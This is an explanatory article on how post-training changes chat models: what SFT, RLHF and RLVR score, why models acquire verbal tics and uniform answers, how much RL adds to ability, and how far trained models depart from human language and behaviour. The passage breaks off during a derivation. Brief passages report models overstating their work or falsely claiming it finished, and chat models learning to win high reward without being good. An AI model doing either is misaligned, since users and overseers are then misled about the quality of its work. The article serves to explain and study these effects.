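# Why heavy post-training makes chat models more capable and stranger to talk to

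## What is post-training, and what is said to go strange after it?

A large language model is a program that estimates how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next in a text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train chat assistants in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous body of mostly human text, which produces a base model. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it makes the base model answer questions, follow instructions, write working code and solve mathematical problems.

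Users and researchers also report that post-training makes the models odd. The assistants have pet phrases, and some write prose so compressed that a computer scientist has built a translator for it. They tend to give much the same answer each time they are asked a question, and they sometimes claim success on unfinished work. The usual explanation is that post-training rewards a model for something other than sounding like a person. Whether that is right depends on what each stage of training scores.

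### What a base model learns

Pretraining usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more of text from web pages, books, code and documents (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). The model reads a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, and training adjusts the model to lower the average loss.

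Suppose that in some context writers spell "definitely" correctly nine times in ten and write "definately" the other time. A model that assigns these spellings probabilities of 90% and 10% has an average loss of about 0.33. A model that puts 99% on the correct spelling does worse, at about 0.47, because its loss on the tenth case is so large. A model certain of the correct spelling would have an infinite loss. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text, misspellings included. The same holds for opinions, wrong answers, clichés and strange endings to stories, so a base model gains nothing extra by picking the best continuation.

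Real base models only approximate this, and they match text that labs have selected. According to Lambert, labs gather and filter 10 to 20 times as much data as they train on. Newer data mixtures have also made base models more flexible.

Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, shows the practical effect of post-training with a single prompt, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, John McCain's Senate seat, a dated news item about faith-based organizations, a line that looks like a search query about plant breeders' rights, and some calendar facts about 2009. Text like this follows such phrases somewhere on the web. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, treats the same words as a question and replies in two sentences that Bush was president in 2006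 and served from January 2001 to January 2009. Both models give the correct answer, but the post-trained one no longer produces most of the other text that could follow the prompt.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the base model on prompts paired with example answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose 2022 recipe became the standard, used roughly 10,000 such examples, and Tülu 3 used about a million in 2024. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but it is computed on the example answers and falls as the model gives more probability to each of their tokens.

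During supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to match example texts token by token. It doesn't write anything of its own for anyone to judge. SFT is therefore still imitation, but of a much narrower set of texts than the web.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Some qualities of an answer are easy to recognize but hard to specify. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains models for them by using comparisons between answers. Lambert gives the example of a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. One answer says that the Apollo program "culminated in a successful lunar landing in 1969", while the other begins with people building a special rocket. A rater marks the better answer. Training InstructGPT used about 100,000 such comparisons, and training Tülu 3 used about a million.

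Much of the feedback in reinforcement learning from human feedback now comes from other language models. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) lists the judges for several open datasets: people for HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and GPT-4-class models for UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 mixture.

A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices. It gives every answer a number, and developers fit those numbers with the formula

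$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the answer the rater preferred, y_l the other answer, and r the score. The function σ converts a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the chat model receives a prompt and writes its own answers, which researchers call rollouts. The reward model gives each rollout a single score, and the algorithm changes the chat model so that high-scoring rollouts become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Because the score applies to the whole answer, when an answer scores well for being clear and correct, a simple version of the update also makes its incidental phrases more likely.

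The reward model's score is only a stand-in for quality. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check" in August 2024 because it predicts what raters tend to like, not whether an answer solves the problem. He added that developers cannot run RLHF for very long before the chat model finds responses that score highly without being good.

Comparing a model before and after preference training gives a sense of what raters like. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prints two answers from the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 to the question of what RLHF is. After SFT alone, the model writes four plain paragraphs. After preference training, it gives similar information with bold labels, a numbered list of five components, four applications and four challenges. The developers used a version of direct preference optimization (DPO),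 which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model. This version was meant to control length, but the answer still got longer. Lambert's explanation is that people who judge answers quickly often take a long one to be more thorough and trustworthy.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

For some tasks, a program can score the model's output without a rater or reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses problems with a known answer or a set of tests. The model writes a rollout, and the program checks whether the final number is right or the code passes. The Tülu 3 team named the method in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made it famous with its R1 model in 2025.

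Models trained this way usually write a long chain of thought, their working text, before the answer. The basic method checks only the answer, so the reward is the same whether the working text is elegant, clumsy or barely English.

At first, RLVR added little to the compute used in training. The RLHF Book puts R1's RL stage at 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million that DeepSeek used to pretrain the underlying model. RL's share of the compute has been rising since. Current recipes also mix and repeat the stages, so any particular product may not have followed the textbook order given here exactly.

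### What reinforcement learning maximizes

RLHF has a standard objective, and developers can use the same one for RLVR by changing where the reward comes from:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here π is the model in training, treated as a set of probabilities over answers. D is the collection of prompts, x is one prompt from it, and y is an answer the model writes to x. The reward r(x, y) comes from the reward model in RLHF and from the automatic check in RLVR. 𝔼 is the average over prompts and rollouts, so the first term is the model's expected reward.

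The second term is the KL penalty. π_ref is the starting model, usually the one that came out of SFT, kept frozen for reference. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It is the logarithm of an answer's new probability minus the logarithm of its old one, averaged over prompts and the answers the new model writes. For an answer that has become ten times as likely, the difference is about 2.3. β sets the weight of the penalty. With β at 0.1, that answer needs about 0.23 points of extra reward to offset the penalty, and with β at zero it needs none.

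The penalty keeps the model close to the starting model, so it keeps its output close to human text only as far as the starting model's output was.

### The reported habits

Verbal tics are the best-documented of these habits. For *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), the marketing firm Graphite had nine models write articles on the same topics as 10,000 human-written ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 used the pattern "less like a … and more like" about 105 times as often as the human writers.

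Dense prose is a newer complaint. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) gives the example of a Claude model writing "calendar it" in ordinary chat, where most people would write "put it in your calendar". Programmers call a heavier version Claudish, and the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* gives "gated on" and "load-bearing" as examples.

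Sameness across answers is harder to notice, since one person rarely asks the same thing a hundred times. The *'AI mode collapse' directory* on Gwern Branwen's website lists a 2026 test by Jacobs in which ChatGPT was asked to pick random numbers from 1 to 100 and picked some more often than others. People also have favourite numbers, so an uneven spread alone is weak evidence that ChatGPT differs from people. Comparing its picks with those of many people would be more informative.

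Models are also said to be overconfident. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, says that models oversell their work and claim to have finished when they clearly have not. This is based on one researcher's experience, mostly with large and difficult tasks, rather than on measurement.

The strangest examples come from reasoning text. In its chain of thought, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 has produced strings like "disclaim disclaim illusions", which no human would write while solving a problem.

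These may not belong together. RLHF tends to make answers longer, while Claudish packs more into fewer words, so a single cause would have to produce both effects. Clark and colleagues therefore suspect that RLVR causes Claudish.

### Why reward might loosen the tie to human text

The general explanation starts with the difference between how pretraining and RL score a model. Moving away from the way people write raises the loss in pretraining, but in RL only the KL penalty discourages it, and it may increase the reward.

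Clark and colleagues describe this in terms of communication. In their account, human languages have settled into a balance between being easy to produce and easy to understand. A model that imitates human text should inherit that balance without anyone intending it. But a reward for correct answers has no term for being understood, so it does not preserve the balance if training moves the model away from it.

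A model can pick up a habit because the reward doesn't penalise it, as when a checker reads only the last line of a solution, or because the reward favours it. Zamaraeva and colleagues studied the phrase "rather than", which is seven times as frequent in 2026 papers on language processing as in 2019 papers. They found that raters and open reward models prefer text containing it. They conjecture that raters give credit for the contrast because it sounds careful, and that they see only one response, so they don't notice how often the phrase would recur in a long document.

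RLHF keeps a model connected to people through their taste as readers, but what someone likes in a quick comparison can be quite far from what anyone writes. Imitation keeps a model close to people only if people wrote the examples. Developers also put rollouts, which are text generated by a model, into SFT data, so the model being trained learns to imitate a model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives this as one way that goblin metaphors spread through its models.

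### Three claims

Complaints about how assistants write usually combine three claims: that the models write differently from people, that post-training causes the difference, and that the models could not be as capable without it. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others.

For the first, a comparison with human writing is enough, and Druck's figures leave little doubt about particular phrases. The human texts were web articles from before ChatGPT. Another kind of text would change the exact ratios, but is unlikely to account for a factor of 105. The comparison can't show which stage of training a phrase came from, because all nine models were fully trained.

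Testing the second claim requires versions of one model from different points in training. Clark and colleagues had these for Olmo 3 7B, a small open model with a base version, an instruction-following version and a reasoning version. They translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps roughly the same meaning in more ordinary wording, and counted what disappeared. Rare word pairs, for example, became less common after translation, so the model had used them where plainer wording was available. This change was absent or small for the base version, larger for the instruction-following version and largest for the reasoning version. This is good evidence that post-training matters, at least for that family. It does not isolate the effect of the reward, since each stage also adds new data, and the base version could contribute only essays because it cannot hold a conversation. The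 Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* reports that the researchers Juzek and Ward point to the reinforcement learning stage as a possible source of overused words.

The third claim matters most but has the least evidence behind it. If a habit were an unavoidable result of ability, removing it should make the model worse, and equally strong models should all have it. OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward for a playful personality, which was never meant to make the model better at difficult tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of the 21 comparisons that Clark and colleagues made on features linked to reading difficulty, though the confidence intervals were clearly separate in only eight. Druck's score for mannered prose is about 2.5 times the human level for Claude Opus 5 and 1.2 times for OpenAI's GPT-6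 Astra, which is not considered a weak model.

Druck also found that Astra has about 3,700 tells, words and patterns that it overuses compared with people. That is slightly more than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol has. Fewer than half of the tells found across the two models appear in both. Developers can evidently remove particular habits, but so far new ones have replaced them.

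## How much ability does this training add?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the simplest case to start with because its developers applied RL directly to a base model, without supervised fine-tuning. At each training step, the model received 32 questions with checkable answers and wrote 16 answers to each (Guo, Yang et al., *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The model earned points under fixed rules for a correct result and for putting the working and the answer between the right tags.

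The algorithm then compared each answer with the others to the same question. An answer's weight in training is its reward minus the average reward, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

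Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem gave 86.7%. The model's written reasoning also grew much longer. When the developers doubled the length limit late in training, both length and accuracy jumped.

R1-Zero was a poor chat model, and its reasoning mixed English with Chinese. It scored 24.7 on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges chat answers. DeepSeek's finished R1, which was also trained with SFT and a reward model for helpfulness, scored 87.6. On AIME, R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero.

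### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The Allen Institute's Olmo 3, the family in which Clark and colleagues traced the growth of unusual wording, has a fuller public record. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give scores after each stage of post-training. These are for the 32-billion-parameter Instruct version, which answers without a long chain of thought:

| Test | After SFT | After preference training | After RL |
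|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

RL more than doubled the AIME score but did not improve knowledge, and the chat score fell by ten points. On MATH, an easier set of competition problems, the base version scored 43.8 and the finished Instruct version scored 93.4, although the two test set-ups differ somewhat.

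The reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, got most of its ability before RL. It scored 66.2 on AIME 2025 after SFT on long machine-written solutions, 70.7 after preference training, 72.5 after RL, and 78.1 after an RL run three times as long. So how much RL adds depends heavily on what the model has already been trained to imitate. Olmo 3 Think's AlpacaEval score fell from 78.6 before RL to 74.2 after the shorter run and 69.1 after the longer one.

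Frontier models are now far beyond school competitions. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) presents its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. Outsiders can't tell how much RL added to this ability without testing the base models, so the evidence below comes from smaller open models.

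### One attempt or many

A rise from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that the model solves problems it could never solve before. It could also mean that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally. Researchers try to separate these by varying the number of attempts. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the problems in a test. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p each time,

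$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

On an imaginary test of 100 problems, a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 90 problems and no chance on the other 10, so its pass@1 is 4.5%. After RL, the model has an 80% chance on each of 60 problems and no chance on the other 40, so its pass@1 is 48%. The base model overtakes the RL model at 22 attempts per problem, and at 100 attempts it solves about 89 problems while the RL model still solves 60. RL has made the model about ten times as likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but has reduced the number of problems it can solve at all from 90 to 60.

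Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained with RLVR. The RL versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

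With that many attempts, a model may hit the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning for the hardest grade-school problems that the base model had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. Their check on AIME covered only a handful of problems. The curves looked the same for programming, which is more convincing because it's nearly impossible to pass a full set of unit tests by guessing. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the RL model's solutions, but they tested this on only two problems.

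Later work mostly agrees, at least for ordinary mathematics and science. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL, when it always picked the most likely next token, but got right afterwards. When sampled 64 times per problem, the original model answered all 29 correctly at least once. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares 20 released RL models with the reasoning models they started from, under the same token limits. Some of the gain came from finishing within the limit. Where the starting model had enough tokens, the gain was in more reliable answers. The RL models rarely solved problems that their starting models had failed in all eight tries.

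Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 7,500 user prompts, with a reward model scoring the answers. The model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 1.6 to 34.0, and its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test rose from 26.5, about what guessing would give, to 56.2. A few thousand chat prompts can't have taught it that many facts, so the base model must have had much of the knowledge already and failed to produce it when asked.

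DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero is compatible with this. Guo and colleagues write that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that their base model was trained on a good deal of worked reasoning, including web pages with answers from OpenAI's models.

### When the base model almost never succeeds

RL struggles with problems that are out of the model's reach because, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, a problem with no correct rollout gives the training nothing to reinforce. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 16 rollouts contains a success only about 1.6% of the time. Developers need another approach for these problems, such as training the model on easier versions first.

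Given a route to the solution, RL can teach a model to solve problems it rarely or never solved before. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of an artificial family of puzzles in 128 attempts per puzzle, but after RL in stages it solved all of the test puzzles. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) used RL to train a similar model to simplify logic circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model found compressed solutions that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024, and it could reuse the shortcuts with new variables. In their smaller controlled experiments, fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers helped early on but then stalled, with many invalid shortcuts, while RL was more selective.

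In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models on human chess games, fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning and then applied RL to chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL strengthened correct moves that the models already preferred, while on hard puzzles it brought out correct moves they had almost never made. Models that had learned to predict human games better still tended to be stronger after RL.

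Exceptions also appear outside puzzles and games. *KARL* (2026) reports that training search agents with RL improved their results at every number of attempts, whereas the sharpening account predicts gains only at small numbers. In Olmo 3, RL applied directly to the base model raised pass@32 on AIME as well as pass@1. Ettinger and colleagues repeated that training with random rewards and got no improvement, which makes it unlikely that RL was just drawing out memorised test answers. On *MATH-Beyond* (2025), a benchmark of problems that base models fail to solve in 1,024 attempts, one RL model solved 8% of the problems its base model had failed and another solved 21%, given the same number of attempts.

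Part of this dispute is about what counts as new. A model that solves a problem once in 5,000 attempts has about an 81% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row, so a score of zero doesn't prove that the ability was absent. But Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution, so no number of attempts can settle whether a solution was "in" the base model.

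The difference matters less to users. A model that is right nine times in ten is far more useful to someone who can't check its answers than one that is right once in 1,000 attempts. In this practical sense, RL adds a lot of ability. In ordinary mathematics, most of the gain seems to come from making occasional successes reliable, but the puzzle and chess results show that RL can also build procedures that the starting model almost never used. Almost all of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they may understate what much longer RL training does for frontier models.

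### How a way of answering takes over

If RL mostly makes some of a model's existing answers more common, it matters which ones. This is hard to study in public models because outsiders rarely know what was in the pretraining data. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Echo Chamber* by training their own models from scratch, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters.

The researchers pretrained models on general mathematical text mixed with up to three sets of worked problems, each in a recognizable format. TinyGSM has solutions in code written by GPT-3.5. OpenMathInstruct1 has code in a different format, written by Mixtral. OpenMathInstruct2 has solutions in ordinary language from a large Llama model. After pretraining, the models could answer in any format they had seen. The researchers then ran RLVR on grade-school word problems and tracked which format each answer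 used.

The smaller model, trained on all three, switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format during its first pass through the questions, which was also when its accuracy rose fastest. By the end of training, its pass@64 had slipped, much as in the larger models. A stronger KL penalty preserved some answers in ordinary language and gave about the same pass@1.

A simplified calculation shows how one format can take over so fast. Suppose half of a model's answers are in code and half in prose, and that code is right 60% of the time and prose 30%. Each round keeps only the right answers and trains the model to use the two formats in the same proportions as in those answers. After one round, code outnumbers prose two to one. If the accuracies stay the same, the ratio doubles each round, and after five rounds 97% of answers are in code. Zhao and colleagues also tried a method that collected correct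 answers but started each round of fine-tuning from the original model. The shift towards one format was mild, as expected if the effect builds up over rounds.

RL improved the answers as well as reformatting them. After RL on the grade-school questions alone, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on all three sets went from 33.4% to 43.8% on MATH-500, a harder test. The one whose only worked problems came from TinyGSM went from 4.8% to 9.6%.

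RL made answers more uniform even in a small model that had been trained only on TinyGSM and so had no other format to abandon. More of its answers opened with a note repeating the question, as is typical of TinyGSM, and the model came to use one kind of quotation mark around that note instead of two. The kind of quotation mark doesn't affect whether the program gives the right number, but one kind became more common because it appeared in correct answers.

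The same can happen to the phrases in a successful answer, since RL scores the answer as a whole. Some may help. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites a finding that a short opening cue such as "Alright" recovers much of the gain from RL in Qwen3. Presumably the word leads the model into the careful working that usually follows it in the training data. Other phrases may have no effect, like the quotation marks. The favoured style also need not be human, since GPT-3.5 wrote the solutions that the small models converged on.

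Quotation marks in a 150-million-parameter model's answers are very different from "load-bearing" in Claude's English, and *Echo Chamber* doesn't test phrases of that kind. It does show that RL can make a style dominant even when a better one is available. With four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 in its training data, a small model began RL with 62% of its answers in that dataset's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, then moved to TinyGSM's, which was more accurate. A model trained with eight copies began with a similar split but moved toward OpenMathInstruct1's format, although TinyGSM's was again more accurate at the start, and it ended up worse at mathematics than the first model.

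## How far do trained models depart from human language and behaviour?

The small models that drifted toward one machine-written format were doing school arithmetic. To test whether larger chat models have moved away from human language and behaviour more generally, researchers put a base model and its post-trained version in a situation that people have faced, then compare what the models produce with what the people wrote or did.

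### Predicting what people do

The largest study of this kind, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), is about behaviour. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains records of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. Each record is a plain-text transcript of one person's session, including the instructions, what the person saw and what they did. In one experiment, participants press one key if a string such as "seaplane" or "bunkpunk" is an English word and another key if it isn't.

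The test uses the same loss as pretraining but counts only the responses. A model reads the transcript up to each response and predicts what the person did, so a low average loss means it predicts people well. The best model was a base model, Qwen2.5-72B, with an average loss of 1.557, equivalent to giving each actual response a probability of about 21%.

Binz and colleagues compared base and post-trained models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. In almost every pair, the post-trained model was worse at predicting people. They report the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The gap averaged 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models with added training on images.

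These effects are smaller than a d of 0.2, which psychologists usually call small. If the losses followed bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen loss from the instruction-tuned model was higher than one from the base model about 53% of the time. The result is convincing because it points the same way across families, sizes and kinds of post-training. It also holds under a different prompt format, since putting the transcripts in the chat format that post-trained models expect made their predictions worse.

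Post-trained models may predict people's choices less well partly because they are too certain. If 70% of people choose option A over option B, a model that gives A a probability of 95% has a higher average loss (about 0.93) than one that gives it 70% (about 0.61), although both give A the higher probability. If post-training changed only a model's certainty, it would not affect how often the model's top choice matched the person's. Binz and colleagues measured this on experiments with a fixed set of options, and the post-trained models matched people less often. Post-training must therefore also have changed which response the models gave the highest probability.

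The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's mental shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. A model that has learned to solve a puzzle will be bad at predicting the answers of people who get it wrong. So on reasoning tasks, models may depart from human behaviour partly because they have the ability developers wanted.

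The gap between instruction-tuned Qwen models and their base models in predicting people has grown with each version, from d = 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models got better at predicting people over the same period, so the newest chat models may be no worse at it than older ones and may only have fallen further behind their base models. This trend comes from a single company's models.

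Giving the models personal details about each participant, such as age, nationality and questionnaire answers, had almost no effect on prediction (−0.02 to 0.02).

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested how well 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predicted more than 10,000 human decisions in multi-round games of bargaining, persuasion and negotiation. Base models predicted better than their post-trained counterparts by nearly 10 to 1. But post-trained models were better at predicting one-shot textbook games, choices between lotteries, and the first round of the longer games. People tend to play closer to the textbook solution when they have no history with the other player. After a few rounds they retaliate and return favours, which base models predict better.

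This is slightly at odds with the results of Binz and colleagues, who found a gap in every domain, including risky choice. One possible reason is that their transcripts include each person's whole session, so most responses come with a history.

Further training doesn't have to make a model less human-like. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. Centaur predicted people better on kinds of task that were not in its training (d = 0.28, standard error 0.10). That gain is about twice the loss seen in reasoning models, though the uncertainty is wide. Centaur was trained to match people, so the result shows that the target of the extra training matters. It doesn't show that one model could predict people as well as Centaur does and also have a chat assistant's skills.

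### Continuing what people wrote

The cleanest way to compare model and human writing is to give a model the first part of a human text and compare its continuation with the original, because this holds the topic and genre fixed. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) did this with 12,000 English texts, from podcast transcripts and television scripts to academic papers. They asked each model for 500 more words in the same style and measured 66 features of grammar and vocabulary.

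GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate. These are the "-ing" phrases in sentences like "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring". It also used nouns made from verbs and adjectives, such as "development", at about twice the human rate. Instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 showed the same tendencies, while the base versions stayed much closer to human rates. Larger models were no more human-like than smaller ones.

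The vocabulary changed too. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry" at 155 times. The base Llama models also overused some words, but for a more mundane reason. The smaller one used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because a single document repeated it 308 times.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, found a similar ordering with a different set of models. The base version of Llama 3.1 did best overall on their benchmark, which allows for the ordinary variation between two samples of human text.

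Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, used matched continuations of scientific abstracts, fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news. They kept a model's continuation only if its length was within 20% of the human one. Their first measure is how much of the text already exists, word for word, in a large collection of web text from before 2023:

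$$\rho_C(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i$$

Here t is a text of N words and C is the collection. For the word at position i, ℓ_i is the length of the longest run of words starting there that appears somewhere in C. The overlap density, ρ, is the average of these lengths. If a six-word sentence appears whole in the collection, the lengths are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the density is 3.5. If only its first three and last three words appear, as separate phrases, the lengths are 3, 2, 1, 3, 2 and 1, and the density is 2.

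In all five genres, human continuations had the highest density, followed by base models and then post-trained models. The human score may be inflated, because the collection may contain the very articles that the researchers cut in two. A base model could also score higher by reproducing a page it had memorised. An original writer would have a low density too, so a low score isn't necessarily a fault. The measure shows that post-training moves models away from common human phrases, but not whether the new phrases are worse.

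The second measure uses commercial and academic software that tries to detect AI writing. Pangram, the most accurate in the study's tests, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. Only Fast-DetectGPT, which often misclassified human text, flagged the base models' continuations more often.

Machines wrote both kinds of continuation, so detectors like Pangram are evidently responding to something that post-training adds. But a detector trained mostly on the output of chat assistants would learn the assistant style and could miss machine text that is odd in other ways, so these detectors may not be measuring distance from human writing in general. Reinhart and colleagues' results suggest that base models do leave traces. A simple classifier could distinguish base-model text from human text with about 75%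 accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and a more flexible classifier did better.

Anand and colleagues also prompted the models differently, giving base models plain text to continue and post-trained models a chat-style request. When they gave three post-trained models the same plain text, the detection rate was still higher than the base model's by 51 percentage points for Llama, 31 for Qwen and 90 for Gemma. The prompt format therefore accounts for some of the gap, and probably much of it for Qwen.

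### Removing one direction inside the model

Anand and colleagues then looked for the style inside the models. As a language model processes a token, each layer reads and adds to a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The researchers recorded these numbers while a base model and its post-trained version continued the same 25 texts. At each layer, they averaged each model's numbers and subtracted the base average from the post-trained one. The result is a direction, v, that points from the base model's typical state toward the post-trained model's.

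Their method, PASTA, removes this direction while the post-trained model is writing:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,(x \cdot v)\,v$$

Here x is the residual stream, v has length 1, and x · v measures how far x points along v. Setting α to 1 removes all of x's component along v and leaves the rest unchanged. This requires no retraining. The researchers tried the direction from each layer, kept the one that gave the lowest Pangram score on the 25 texts, and tested it on 500 others.

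For Gemma-2-9B, the share of text flagged by Pangram fell from 100% to 2%. The share fell by more than 70 percentage points for seven of the 11 models. In a control experiment on four models, removing a random direction never lowered it by more than 1.6 points. Scores on other detectors usually fell too, but by less.

PASTA almost completely failed on two models from the Allen Institute. Pangram's detection rate fell only from 95.6% to 89.8% for Olmo 3 7B Instruct, and from 99% to 93% for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3. Another detector, Binoculars, flagged both models more often after PASTA was applied. Anand and colleagues take this to mean that the strength of the signature, and whether a single direction can capture it, vary with the training recipe. Both models had RLVR as well as preference training, but two models from one laboratory are too few to tell whether that is why PASTA failed.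 The smallest Qwen model also barely changed, so size may matter too.

The edited text was somewhat worse. A Claude model acting as judge scored the post-trained models' continuations 0.76 points above the PASTA versions for fluency and 0.74 points above them for relevance. The gaps between post-trained and base models were much larger, at 1.69 and 2.82 points. The trade-off looks favourable, but the average may understate the loss of quality in models where PASTA worked, because two of the five models tested were Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, whose style it had hardly changed. The test also covered only continuations of prose, so it did not show whether the models could still solve mathematical problems or write code.

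### Do raters teach models to "delve"?

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, certain words, most famously "delve", became far more common in scientific abstracts. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Tom Juzek and Zina Ward examined possible reasons, including the training text, the method of choosing the next token and human feedback. Their follow-up experiment tested the role of human feedback.

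Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and instruction-tuned versions of a small Llama model continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The tuned version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version, and it used 813 of these significantly more often than the human-written second halves did. So, at least for this model and genre, post-training increases the use of words that people use less often than the tuned model does.

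Some of the increases look more dramatic than they are because the words were rare to begin with. "Nuanced" rose by 8,343%, but from 0.6 uses per million words, which is one or two uses in the whole sample. "Underscore" as a verb, which rose from 4.3 to 124.9 uses per million, is a more reliable example.

Juzek and Ward then imitated the rating stage. They had Llama write many versions of the same abstracts and picked 30 pairs of similar length, each with one version that had many of the favoured words and one that had few. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. After careless participants were removed, the raters preferred the version with more of the favoured words in 52.4% of 4,039 choices.

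That is a slight preference, but training can magnify it. Under the reward-model formula given earlier, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a difference in score of about 0.096. The standard objective, with its KL penalty of weight β, also has a known best solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

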